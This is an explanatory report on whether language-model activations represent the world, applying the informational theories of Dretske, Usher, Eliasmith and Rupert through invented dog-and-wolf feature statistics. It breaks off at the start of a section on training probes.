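# Can language model activations represent the world? Informational theories of mental representation applied to neural networks

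## What it would mean for an activation to represent something

A mental representation, as philosophers and cognitive scientists use the term, is an internal state that is about something. For example, the thought that the dog is asleep refers to the dog, and it is true if the dog is asleep and false if it isn't. Informational theories try to explain how a physical state could be about anything, starting from probability. Very roughly, a brain state is about dogs because its occurrence makes it more likely that there is a dog around. The philosopher Fred Dretske published the best-known early version in 1981, with people and animals in mind. The question arises again for large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which in the simplest case have only processed text.

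In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein hypothesize that a model's activations, the temporary patterns of numbers inside it while it processes a text, refer to objects in the world and have truth conditions. A state has truth conditions if some ways the world could be would make it true and others would make it false. The hypothesis is about the activations themselves, not the sentences a chatbot prints, which readers would take to be about Paris or the weather regardless of what happened inside the model.

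Goldstein and Levinstein raise an obvious reason to doubt that language models represent the world. The main phase of training rewards a model for predicting text, with no direct reward for accuracy about the world, and a text-only model has never seen a rainbow or picked up a hammer. Whether this rules out representation depends on what representation requires. They draw five conditions from the philosophical literature and argue that language models meet all of them. The most basic is that internal states carry information about the world.

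### How a language model computes

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called an embedding. At this stage, the vector for "cat" in the prompt "The cat sat on the" is the same as it would be with any other words around it.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention updates the vector at every position with a weighted mixture of information from that position and earlier ones, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result. After a few layers, the vector at "sat" may reflect the fact that a cat did the sitting. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), attention makes it possible for the model to connect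 "it" with "class". After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, high for "mat" and low for "aardvark". To write more than one token, the system picks a likely one, adds it to the prompt and repeats the computation.

An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one position. The weights are the numbers that determine how it computes them. Training sets the weights. Given the opening of *Anna Karenina* up to "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", an algorithm adjusts them so that "way" becomes a little more probable next time, and it repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then adjust the weights further, using sample conversations and ratings of the model's answers. The weights normally stay fixed after release, while activations change with every prompt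 and last only as long as the computation needs them.

What a model has learned about Paris is stored in its weights even when nobody is asking about Paris, whereas an activation exists only while the model is processing a particular text. Mallory's *Representation in LLMs* therefore distinguishes the contents stored in weights from the contents of the vectors that pass through the network. Goldstein and Levinstein's hypothesis is about the vectors. An activation is more like a person's passing thought than their standing knowledge, though we shouldn't rely much on this comparison.

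Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers a convenient simplification for thinking about a single activation. If s is the input and h(s) is the activation at a chosen layer and position, the encoder is everything the network does to get from s to h(s), and the decoder is everything it does afterwards to get from h(s) to an output. (In a real transformer, the two are never so neatly separated, because later layers also use activations at other positions.) One can then ask what in the input, or behind it, makes h(s) come out as it does, and what difference h(s) makes to the output. Informational theories are mostly concerned with the encoder's side.

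### Vehicle, content and error

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the thing that does the representing, from its content, which is the object it refers to or the condition under which it is true. The lines of ink on a map are a vehicle, and their content is that the river runs east of the town. In a brain, the vehicle might be the firing rate of some neurons. In a language model, it would be an activation, or some part or pattern of activations. These vehicles take part in the computation and have effects.

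Writing about neural networks often uses the word "feature" both for something inside the network and for the thing in the world it responds to. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an online post by a philosopher of cognitive science, collects examples from well-known papers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks. In one paper, "feature" refers in some places to edge detectors in a network's early layers and in others to dogs' heads. In this report, a feature is always a direction or pattern in the space of possible activations that responds to one recognisable property. This definition deliberately leaves open whether the pattern has that property as its content.

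It is also not obvious which part of the network to treat as the vehicle. Harding takes the whole set of activations that a component produces across the inputs of a task. Mallory argues that a transformer probably has several kinds of vehicle, including directions in the embedding space and the distances between activations that attention compares. "The activation refers to Paris" is therefore shorthand, because what refers to Paris, if anything does, may be one direction among thousands in a vector that also carries other information.

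A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with a frog whose neural state is usually triggered by flies but occasionally by a bee. If the state represents whatever triggers it, its content is fly-or-bee, so a bee fits that content and the frog has made no mistake. That account is incomplete, because we call the state a representation of flies partly to explain why the frog snaps at a bee.

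Harding gives an example involving BERT, an older language model. Suppose that BERT has learned to sort grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but it rejects the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher might suggest that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. The suggestion may be false, but it makes sense only if a state inside BERT can have the content *verb* when the word is a noun. Harding therefore lists the possibility of misrepresentation as a criterion for representing a property, along with the requirements that the state carry information about the property and that the system use that information.

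### Three senses of "representation"

In *Intro to the Symposium*, which introduces a special journal issue on representation in neuroscience and AI, Sprevak and Fallon report a marked lack of agreement about what "representation" means. Much of the confusion about language models comes from conflating three uses of the word.

In machine learning, any intermediate activation is called a representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the loosest version of this usage, in which every non-constant function of some data represents that data. The usage is harmless, and it lets an engineer ask whether one layer's representations are tidier than another's without first settling a dispute in the philosophy of mind. But it makes Goldstein and Levinstein's hypothesis trivial, since a model's activations are then representations by definition.

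Cognitive scientists usually use "representation" more narrowly, to mean a state of a component whose content helps explain what the whole system does. Harding illustrates this with an invented test of GPT-3. The model is given the sentence "the doctor told the patient she was unwell" and asked who was unwell. It answers "the patient", but when "she" is replaced with "he", it answers "the doctor". One hypothesis is that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male. If so, a state inside the model has that content, and the answer would have been different if that state had been different. Philosophers call such representations sub-personal because they belong to parts of a system. Yetman's *Representation in Large Language Models* likewise ties attributing sub-personal representations to analysing particular things that models do.

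A person who believes that the doctor is a man will, other things being equal, act on that belief and be surprised if the doctor turns out to be a woman. Saying that a component of GPT-3 represents the doctor as male does not imply that GPT-3 believes anything.

Here, a representation is a state of a component with a content that helps explain behaviour. This is a more demanding notion than the engineer's, and the gap may be wide. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that AI's concept of representation differs fundamentally from cognitive science's on content, misrepresentation and use. Representation in this sense is also less demanding than belief. Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that models have internal representations of the world, but they think belief and desire also require robust dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for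 those inconclusive. One can therefore accept their hypothesis about activations and suspend judgement on whether ChatGPT believes anything.

Harding allows that nothing in a language model may meet the standard. The true explanations of what a model does might involve only points moving through a high-dimensional space, or only the mapping from inputs to outputs. Talk of what the model represents would then be a mistake, though a natural one. Deciding whether this is so still requires an account of what it would be for a model to represent something.

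### Why start from information

Most philosophers who have tried to give such an account wanted a naturalistic one, which would explain what makes a state about dogs without using "about", "means", "refers" or any related word. *Information and Content* quotes Jerry Fodor's 1987 statement of the motive: "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else." The thought is that aboutness will not appear alongside charge and spin among the basic properties in physics, so it either consists of something more basic or does not exist.

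Much ordinary meaning depends on convention. For example, the sign "%" means percent because people have agreed that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that this kind of meaning rests on prior arrangements among people who can already think, so the content of thought must come from somewhere else. By the same standard, a direction in a model's activation space does not itself represent Paris if it is about Paris only because a researcher has labeled it "Paris" on a chart.

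Resemblance also fails to explain what a state represents, though it looks more promising. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper did much to start the modern discussion, gives a simple counterexample. Judy and Trudy are identical twins. A photograph of Judy looks exactly as much like Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she stood in front of the camera. This suggests looking for a connection in the world between the state and what it represents. Such connections are common. Smoke means fire, twenty rings in a stump mean that the tree was twenty years old, and a rising column of mercury means that the temperature is going up.

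These cases are attractive because what they mean doesn't depend on what anyone says. Dretske, in *Epistemology and Information*, points out that people could agree to change what the word "smoke" means, but not what smoke indicates. Tracks in the snow likewise mean something before anyone finds out what it is. The philosopher Paul Grice called this natural meaning, and Dretske identifies it with information. Because it needs no interpreter, it looks like the right starting point for a theory that can't assume one.

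The drawback is that natural meaning can't be false. If a girl's red spots mean that she has measles, then she has measles. If she turns out not to have it, the spots never meant that she did. But the sentence "She has measles" can be false, and so can the thought. Informational theories are therefore attempts to build meaning that can be false out of natural meaning, and much of the argument over them is about whether this can be done.

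### Measuring information

To make "carries information about" precise, philosophers borrowed from the mathematical theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. The basic notion is conditional probability. The probability of A given B is the share of B-cases that are also A-cases:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

If a forest ranger sees smoke on twenty days and finds a fire on nineteen of them, the probability of fire given smoke in the ranger's records is 0.95, however rare fires are over the whole year.

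Entropy measures how uncertain one is about something before looking. If Z can take several values z, each with probability p(z), its entropy in bits is

H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂ (1/p(z))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Dretske imagines eight employees who draw lots for an unpleasant job; with each equally likely to lose, the uncertainty about who gets it is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The conditional entropy H(Z|h) is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, for someone who knows h. Average mutual information is the difference between the two:

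I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

Let Z be whether a door is open, with even odds, and let h be the reading of a sensor that is right 90% of the time in either state. Before the reading, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the door. Afterward, one possibility has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The reading therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about the door. *Channel Capacity* (Roweis, 2005) gives the general rule that, for an evenly balanced source, the information carried is 1 minus the entropy of the error rate.

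The amount of information the sensor carries depends on how often the door is open, as well as on the sensor itself. If the door is open 99% of the time, the same sensor carries only about 0.025 bits, because there is little uncertainty to remove. A broken sensor stuck on "open" would then be right 99% of the time but carry no information.

For a language model, Z might be whether the city named in a prompt is in Europe, and h the activation at the city's name. A network with fixed weights always computes the same activation for the same input, so the probabilities have to come from a population of prompts. How much information an activation carries therefore depends partly on which prompts we include.

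Mutual information is objective once the population is fixed, and in principle measurable, but it falls well short of content. If we rewired the door sensor to be wrong 90% of the time, the mutual information would still be about 0.53 bits, because anyone who knew about the wiring could learn as much from a reliably wrong reading as from a reliably right one. Baker and colleagues make a similar point with someone who puts on glasses that flip the visual image and reaches left for an object on the right. This person's visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so the amount of information can't explain the mistake. Mutual information is also symmetric, so fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire. Representation is not symmetric, since a thought about a dog represents the dog but the dog does not represent the thought.

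Shannon's theory also doesn't specify what a signal is a signal of. As Dretske explains, it can measure how closely a lantern signal in a tower depends on the enemy's route, but it doesn't specify the signal's content, that the enemy is coming by sea. The measure is an average over all the possible signals and routes, whereas a theory of content has to specify the content of a particular state on a particular occasion. Dretske therefore used the probability of a single fact given a single signal, and required that probability to be 1.

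## Dretske's account: information as certainty

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarises the theory that he had published as a book two years earlier. It rests on one definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r and k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

Here s is an object or situation, F is a property it might have, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if its reading makes this certain and it wasn't certain without the reading. Suppose I already know that your own pieces occupy all but two of the squares your knight could have reached. If you tell me that the knight isn't on one of those two squares, you also tell me that it is on the other.

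The mention of knowledge is awkward because Dretske also wants to explain knowledge in terms of information. He replied to critics that one could apply the definition again to whatever the receiver knew, and so on until no prior knowledge was left. Scarantino writes in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* that nobody seems to have worked this out in detail. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián replace the receiver's knowledge with background conditions. A signal then carries the information that p if and only if p has probability 1 given the signal and the background conditions, and less than 1 given those conditions alone. This version suits language models better because it doesn't assume that anything in the network already knows something.

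Information, like natural meaning, therefore can't be false. Dretske also requires the connection between signal and fact to be lawful. If your phone rings by coincidence whenever a stranger dials someone else's number, the ringing carries no information about the stranger.

Without the requirement of lawfulness, a neural network would satisfy the definition trivially. Suppose that no two prompts in some collection produce exactly the same activation. Each activation then occurs only once, so relative to the collection it makes everything about that occasion certain, including the weather outside the data centre. But the activation would have been the same in different weather, so it carries no information about the weather. The useful question is what must be true whenever the network computes an activation of a given type, such as any activation on one side of a boundary in activation space.

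### Why Dretske requires probability 1

Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1 rather than a lower threshold such as 0.9. One is that, with a lower threshold, a signal could carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and a signal makes it 0.91 probable that a car is red and 0.91 probable that it is a Ford. If the two are independent, the probability of a red Ford is only about 0.83, so the signal would carry the information that the car is red and the information that it is a Ford, but not that it is a red Ford.

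Another reason for requiring certainty is what Dretske calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A, just as a perfect photocopy of a perfect photocopy loses nothing. The principle fails with any threshold below 1. Suppose each link in a chain is 95% reliable, independently of the others. The probability that all n links hold is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.86 for three links and below one half for fourteen. (The last copy could still match the original if two errors happened to cancel.) With a threshold of 0.9, each link in a three-link chain would carry the information, but the chain as a whole would not.

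Language models are usually at the end of such chains. News of a fire may pass through five links before the network computes anything: from a witness to a reporter, to an editor, to a website that rewrites the story, to a user, who pastes a paragraph into a prompt.

Dretske's remaining reason is that no lower threshold preserves the connection between information and knowledge. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that it is red. You also don't know that your ticket will lose a fair lottery with a million tickets, even though it almost certainly will. Any threshold below 1 would also be arbitrary. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, ask why the threshold should be 0.95 rather than 0.949.

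Suppes, in *Probability and information*, rejects the requirement. If your lawyer is on holiday and the office has an itinerary, the office has information about where the lawyer is, even though it can't be certain. Particle counters miss some particles and register others that weren't there, but it would be absurd to conclude that counting experiments convey no information. Suppes also disagrees with the xerox principle, because he thinks that information decays as people pass it on, and that we expect and allow for this.

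I[...]

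## Usher's account: content as the best statistical match

Dretske requires certainty, so very few states of a brain or a neural network carry much information on his account, and any lower threshold looks arbitrary. In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, Usher (2001) replaces the threshold with a comparison between possible causes. He proposes that a concept represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, even if something outside that class caused it this time. If dogs trigger a state much more reliably than wolves do, the state represents dogs, so when a wolf triggers it at dusk, the state misrepresents the wolf as a dog.

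Artiga and Sebastián reduce the proposal to two inequalities. Suppose that a system has internal states R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, and that S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on are the things it might represent. Then Rᵢ represents Sᵢ if and only if both of these hold for every other j:

P(Rᵢ|Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ|Sⱼ)

P(Sᵢ|Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ|Rⱼ)

The upper inequality holds if Sᵢ sets off Rᵢ more reliably than anything else does, which makes Sᵢ the best trigger of Rᵢ. The lower inequality holds if Sᵢ is more probable given Rᵢ than given any other state of the system, which makes Rᵢ the best indicator of Sᵢ. So a state represents its best trigger, provided that it is also the best indicator of that trigger.

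The proviso deals with cases like one from Artiga and Sebastián, in which an animal has a group of neurons, MAMMAL, that respond to mammals of all kinds. In the animal's surroundings, dogs trigger these neurons best, but we wouldn't want to say that MAMMAL means dog. If the brain also has a more selective group, DOG, then a dog is more probable when DOG fires than when MAMMAL fires, so only DOG can represent dogs.

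### Deriving the conditions

Usher bases the account on Shannon's theory, but not on the average quantity that gave the door sensor its 0.53 bits. The relevant quantity concerns one state and one thing, and its usual name is pointwise mutual information:

pmi(R;S) = log₂ [P(R|S) / P(R)]

If S makes R eight times as probable as it would otherwise be, their pointwise mutual information is 3 bits. If S makes no difference to R, the value is 0, and if S makes R less probable, it is negative. We can also think of this value as how much learning S reduces our surprise at R. *Greatest surprise reduction semantics* (Weissglass, 2020) uses tools of this kind to build a later causal theory. Average mutual information is the average of the pointwise values for every pairing of a state with a thing, weighted by how often each pairing occurs. Unlike the pointwise value, it is never negative.

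By the definition of conditional probability, P(R|S)/P(R) and P(S|R)/P(S) both equal P(R and S)/(P(R) × P(S)), so we can write the pointwise quantity either way round. Now hold the state fixed and ask which thing has the highest value with it. We have to compare

log₂ [P(Rᵢ|Sᵢ) / P(Rᵢ)] with log₂ [P(Rᵢ|Sⱼ) / P(Rᵢ)]

P(Rᵢ) is the same on both sides, and a larger number always has a larger logarithm, so we can drop P(Rᵢ) and the logarithm and compare P(Rᵢ|Sᵢ) with P(Rᵢ|Sⱼ). This gives the best-trigger condition. To find which state has the highest value with a fixed thing, we rewrite the quantity using the probability of the thing given the state. P(Sᵢ) then drops out, which gives the best-indicator condition. Only the order of the values matters, so Usher doesn't have to decide how much information is enough.

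Many share Dretske's complaint that Shannon's theory doesn't specify a signal's content. Isaac (2018) disputes it in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information* and traces the relevant notion of content to Alan Turing's wartime work at Bletchley Park. Pointwise comparisons at least concern individual states, unlike the average.

### Dogs and wolves

Suppose we run 1,000 passages through a language model and track two features, D and M. A feature fires on a passage if its activation exceeds a fixed level.

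| | Dogs | Wolves | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 50 | 50 | 900 | 1,000 |
| D fires on | 45 | 20 | 9 | 74 |
| M fires on | 48 | 48 | 4 | 100 |

D fires on 90% of the dog passages, 40% of the wolf passages and 1% of the rest, so dogs are its best trigger. Of its 74 firings, 45 are on dog passages, so the probability of a dog given D is 45/74, or 0.61. For M it is 48/100, or 0.48. D is therefore the better indicator of dogs as well. If no other features are in competition, D represents dogs, and its 20 firings on wolf passages are errors. (The example treats a passage about dogs as if dogs themselves had set off D. The word "dog" is a rival candidate, and theories of this kind tend to favour such nearer causes.)

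D's pointwise value is about 3.6 bits with dogs, 2.4 bits with wolves and −2.9 bits with passages about neither. The average mutual information between the topic and whether D fires is about 0.24 bits. Yetman's account of representation in language models uses this average and requires only that it be greater than zero, which D easily satisfies for wolves as well as for dogs. Yetman also requires that the system be able to exploit the information, so the average doesn't have to determine the content by itself, whereas Usher's account relies on the statistics to pick out a single content.

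Informational theories also have to explain why D means dog and not dog-or-wolf, when both dogs and wolves set it off. This is called the disjunction problem. D fires on 65 of the 100 passages about dogs or wolves (0.65), a lower rate than the 0.90 for dogs alone. The rate for a combined class is always a weighted average of the rates for its parts, so it can't be higher than the highest of them.

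D's content is still dog if wolves become ten times as common and D and M respond at the same rates as before. With 500 wolf passages, 50 dog passages and 450 about neither, D fires on about 250 passages, 200 of them about wolves, so around four-fifths of its firings are now errors. But dogs still trigger D at a rate of 0.90, compared with 0.40 for wolves, and a dog is still more probable given D (0.18) than given M (0.09).

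Dan Lloyd's simpler theory, as described in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation* (Aizawa, 1994), gives a different result. It holds that a state represents whatever event has the highest conditional probability given that state. On this theory, D represents dogs in the original population. Once wolves are common, the probability of a wolf given D is 0.80, so D represents wolves. Usher's phrase "most likely to have caused it" therefore needs some care. Someone who saw D fire in the population with many wolves, and had to bet on the cause, should bet on a wolf. Dogs are the likelier cause only in the statistician's sense of likelihood, meaning that D is more likely to fire given a dog than given a wolf.

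Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, considers a biological case of this kind. A vulnerable animal may expect danger so strongly that most of its alarms are false. The alarms are still about danger, because danger sets them off more reliably than anything else does. Usher treats such mistakes as part of the normal working of a noisy system that sorts things by probability, rather than as signs of malfunction.

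### Eliasmith's and Rupert's versions

Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, reached a similar view at about the same time. A neural state refers to the set of events, among those causally connected with it, that has the strongest statistical dependence with it across all stimulus conditions. The causal requirement excludes cases in which two mental states merely share a cause. Eliasmith (2005), in *A New Perspective on Representational Problems*, complains that neuroscientists usually measure how probable a response is given a stimulus, although an animal has only the response and must work back to the stimulus. The two directions can give quite different results. In recordings from a motion-sensitive neuron in the blowfly, the expected firing for a given velocity follows an S-shaped curve, but the best estimate of the velocity from the firing is close to a straight line. Unlike Usher,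 Eliasmith separates what a state refers to from the properties it ascribes to that thing. In *Neurosemantics and Categories*, also from 2005, these properties depend partly on what one can decode from the state for further use. If one can decode both an object's position and the square of its position from the same neurons, the neurons represent position, because the square is a function of position and position is a standard quantity in the sciences.

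Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, keeps only the comparison between triggers. The theory covers certain symbols for natural kinds in a "language of thought", a hypothesised system of mental symbols. A kind's success rate for a symbol is the number of occasions on which its members caused the thinker to use that symbol, divided by the number on which they caused the thinker to use any mental symbol. The symbol refers to the kind with the highest rate. Perhaps only 5% of my uses of the mental symbol for horses are caused by horses, and most of the rest come from reasoning or other people's talk. But on over 99% of the occasions when horses cause me to use any mental symbol, they cause me to use that one. Cows on dark nights have a very low success rate for the same symbol. Since Rupert doesn't compare symbols with one another, two of them can refer to the same kind.

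Rupert allows only natural kinds as candidates, meaning any kinds that are useful in scientific explanations that don't appeal to thoughts or meanings. Some limit seems necessary. Suppose that ten of the 50 dog passages concern spaniels, and that D and M fire on all ten. Spaniels then trigger D at a rate of 1, compared with 0.90 for dogs in general. A spaniel is also more probable given D (10/74, or 0.14) than given M (10/100, or 0.10). So if spaniels are a candidate, D represents spaniels, not dogs. M intuitively represents canines, but canines, dogs and wolves all trigger it at the same rate (0.96), so no candidate comes out ahead and M represents nothing.

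Rupert discusses similar cases involving tigers. The most stereotypical tigers might have a higher success rate than tigers in general, but Rupert excludes them as a possible content because they are not a natural kind. If tigers and mammals have equally high rates relative to the symbol for mammals, Rupert assigns it both. This is harmless because all tigers are mammals, so the combined content is still just mammals. But allowing only natural kinds seems too restrictive for language models. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers have found features for code errors and for particular entities in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and neither is a natural kind. If code errors can be contents, we need another reason to exclude stereotypical tigers.

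### Duplicates and ambiguity in a network

Goldstein and Levinstein cite Usher for the idea that a state carries information about something by making it more probable. By this test, D also carries information about wolves, since their probability rises from 0.05 to 0.27 when D fires. The test alone therefore can't determine what D represents. Usher's full account can, but it fits language models less well.

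Suppose a later layer has a feature, E, which fires on 46 dog passages, 20 wolf passages and nine others. The probability of a dog given E is 46/75, or 0.613, compared with 0.608 given D, so E is now the best indicator of dogs. D now represents nothing, because dogs are still its best trigger and it therefore cannot represent anything else. This change depends on a single dog passage, and D itself works exactly as it did before.

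We should expect near-duplicates like E. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to the vector it receives, so later layers usually still contain the information that earlier layers extracted, often in a sharper form. After a sentence about a dog, the activations at several words may carry the information that it mentioned a dog. Within a layer, many units (the individual numbers that make up an activation) may each carry some of this information. By Usher's conditions, at most one of these states represents dogs.

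Artiga and Sebastián make the same objection about brains. According to the intersensory redundancy hypothesis, people perceive a moving object's path better when sight and sound carry the same information about it. Suppose one network in the visual cortex and another in the auditory cortex both represent the path. On Usher's account, if the path is even slightly more probable given one network's activity than given the other's, only that network can represent it. If the probabilities are equal, neither can, because the account requires a strictly higher probability. The hypothesis may be false, but it is coherent and testable, so a definition of representation shouldn't rule it out.

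One reply is to treat D and E as parts of a single larger vehicle. Eliasmith already takes the vehicles in brains to be patterns of activity over populations of neurons, not single cells. But if we allow combinations of features, there are far too many candidates. Suppose that D and E fire together on 44 dog passages, 12 wolf passages and one other. Their joint firing is a better indicator of dogs (44/57, or 0.77) than either feature alone, and more specific patterns are better still. If a pattern occurs on just two of the dog passages and nowhere else, the probability of dogs given that pattern is 1. Dogs are also the most likely thing to trigger it, with a probability of 0.04 against 0 for everything else. It would easily beat D, even though it misses 96% of the dog passages. (Strictly, even this pattern has no content if other patterns tie with it at 1.) So we need to know which states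 to compare before we apply the conditions, and the conditions don't specify which. We could compare only states within a single layer, and then both D and E would represent dogs. But that wouldn't help with duplicates within a layer, and it is hard to see why a boundary between layers should matter to content.

The best-trigger condition raises the opposite worry, that a state can have only one content. Artiga and Sebastián give an example from colour vision. The human eye has only three types of cone cell, so different mixtures of wavelengths can produce the same response in the visual cortex. Suppose that two such colours, C₁ and C₂, both produce a response R, and that C₁ does so slightly more reliably. R then represents only C₁, and every response to C₂ is an error, even if C₂ is the most common colour after C₁. Intuitively, the content of R is C₁-or-C₂. But a disjunction can't produce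 R at a higher rate than its more reliable member does, so the condition rules out C₁-or-C₂ just as it ruled out the unwanted content dog-or-wolf.

In neural networks, single units often respond to several unrelated things. Imagine one that fires on 80% of passages about dogs and 79% of passages about tax law. By Usher's conditions it can represent dogs but not tax law, and a small change in the rates would reverse this. The unit may be the wrong vehicle. Goldstein and Levinstein describe sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, each ideally responding to one property. If features are the vehicles, some ambiguities among units disappear. The colour example remains ambiguous because the whole response is the same for both colours.

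Rupert anticipated a problem of this kind. Under his amended rule, a symbol refers to more than one kind if those kinds have "equal or roughly equal success rates", no other kind has a substantially higher rate, and the kinds with lower rates are substantially behind. Artiga and Sebastián consider relaxing both of Usher's inequalities in a similar way. The results for our example are attractive at first. M represents dogs and wolves together, and both D and E represent dogs, since 0.608 and 0.613 are roughly equal.

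Artiga and Sebastián aren't satisfied, because ambiguous states and duplicates surely often have unequal probabilities. An early layer of our model might have a crude dog feature that fires on 40 dog passages, 25 wolf passages and 20 others, and that later layers refine into D. The probability of a dog given that this feature fires is 0.47, which is not roughly equal to 0.61, yet the feature seems to represent dogs, only badly.

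They also object that rough equality can't distinguish an ambiguous state from one that is regularly wrong. If D had fired on 85% of wolf passages from the start, it might mean dog-or-wolf, or the model might be very bad at telling wolves from dogs. The probabilities are the same either way, and Rupert's rule always treats the state as ambiguous, so it counts an error as part of the state's meaning if the error happens often enough. A more generous reading of "roughly" might rescue the crude dog feature, but it would make this problem worse by counting more errors as second meanings.

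It is also unclear how to set the limits of "roughly" without an arbitrary threshold, which Usher's approach was supposed to avoid. Rupert suggests using statistical significance to decide when one success rate is really higher than another. But significance depends on sample size. The difference between 46 and 45 dog passages out of 50 is not significant, but the same difference in rates over a million dog passages would be.

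### Which probabilities count

The probabilities so far come from an invented collection of passages. For a real model, they might come from the training corpus, the prompts people send, or the inputs to a particular task. This choice matters much more for the best-indicator condition than for the best-trigger condition. How reliably dogs trigger D doesn't depend on how common dogs are, though it does depend on which dog passages we include, since 0.90 is an average over easy and hard ones. But the probability that a dog is present, given that D has fired, depends on how common dogs are relative to other things that trigger D.

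Suppose wolves become ten times rarer than they were originally, so that five passages are about wolves, 50 about dogs and 945 about neither. D now fires on about 56 passages and M on 57. The probability that a passage is about dogs is 0.80 given D and 0.84 given M. M still can't tell dogs from wolves, but this matters little when wolves are so rare. M is now the better indicator of dogs, so D no longer represents them. M doesn't represent them either, because dogs and wolves still trigger it equally well.

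This makes deployed use an unattractive source for the probabilities. If a veterinary practice and a wolf sanctuary both use our model, and someone at each pastes in the same paragraph about a sick dog, the model performs the same computation in both places. Yet D represents dogs at the sanctuary, where wolves come up often, and nothing at the practice, where they almost never do. Artiga and Sebastián object that theories of this kind would let us change the content of a frog's mental state by killing some bees, and this looks like the same problem. If content is supposed to help explain what the model does with the paragraph, it shouldn't differ between two places where the model does the same thing.

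Using the inputs to a single task makes sense if we only want to explain how a model performs that task, as Harding does. They can't be the right choice in general, because the researcher chooses them. Eliasmith warns that a poor choice of stimuli can badly distort the statistics. If an experimenter presents only one stimulus, its probability is 1, however often it occurs in nature. A test set without wolves would likewise hide the main difference between D and M. If content depended on a researcher's choice of test set, it would also require an interpreter, which informational theories were supposed to avoid.

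Eliasmith recommends using the stimuli that occur naturally. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is probably the training corpus, which is at least the same for every customer and helps explain why the model has the features it has. But training happens in stages with different kinds of text, and it isn't obvious which stage should count. The corpus is also part of the model's past, whereas Usher thinks that content depends on how a system sorts things now. Usher cites work by Freedman and colleagues on monkeys that had learned to sort pictures of cats and dogs. Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded to cats. When the task changed to sorting by another trait, such as whether the animals had long legs, some of these neurons began to respond to that trait instead. Usher concludes that they now represent animals with long legs, even though they responded to cats for longer.

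That seems a reasonable case of content shifting, but it differs from the practice and the sanctuary because the monkeys' neurons changed how they responded. The equivalent for a language model would be further training, which changes the weights. Giving the same model a different mixture of prompts changes only how often its features receive each kind of input.

Usher suggests a practical way to choose the probabilities. Critics have objected that nobody could count all the possible situations in which a state might occur. Usher replies that we need only the order of the probabilities, so we can use a neutral context and assume that the situations favouring one answer balance those favouring another. For D, a collection with equal numbers of dog and wolf passages may look neutral, but D's content still depends on how much unrelated text the collection includes. If we keep 50 of each and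 add unrelated text to reach 10,000 passages, D fires on 164 passages and M on 140, and the probability of a dog is 0.27 given D and 0.34 given M. D loses its content again, this time because its rare false alarms on unrelated text add up. Dog passages make up half a percent of this collection, which is probably more than in a real corpus.

Alternatively, we could use the probabilities a system would have under better conditions than the actual ones. *Propositional content in signalling systems* (Birch, 2014) proposes something like this for simple signalling systems. A signal's content depends on the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, roughly the nearest stable outcome of evolution at which different circumstances get different signals. For a language model, the counterpart might be the network we would get if training continued until dogs and wolves no longer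 activated the same features. There may not be one nearest network of this kind, and D may no longer be recognisable in it.

A simpler solution is to follow Rupert and drop the best-indicator condition. D's content then stays the same after the change from sanctuary to practice, the extra unrelated text and the arrival of E. The drawback is that MAMMAL, which responds slightly better to dogs than to other mammals, now means dog. We can avoid this by counting near ties as ties, but then we have to decide how close counts as a tie.

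## What probes show about the information in activations

The dog and wolf counts came from an invented model whose features we had already identified. In a real model, an activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody knows in advance which of them, if any, vary with dogs. Researchers find out by training a probe, a separate classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activations alone.

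### Training and testing a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model's activations carry information about whether a city is in Europe. We collect a few thousand prompts, each naming a city, and label them "Europe" or "elsewhere". We run the model on each prompt and save the activation at the last token of the city's name, at one layer. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. We set aside about a fifth of the prompts and train the probe on the rest.

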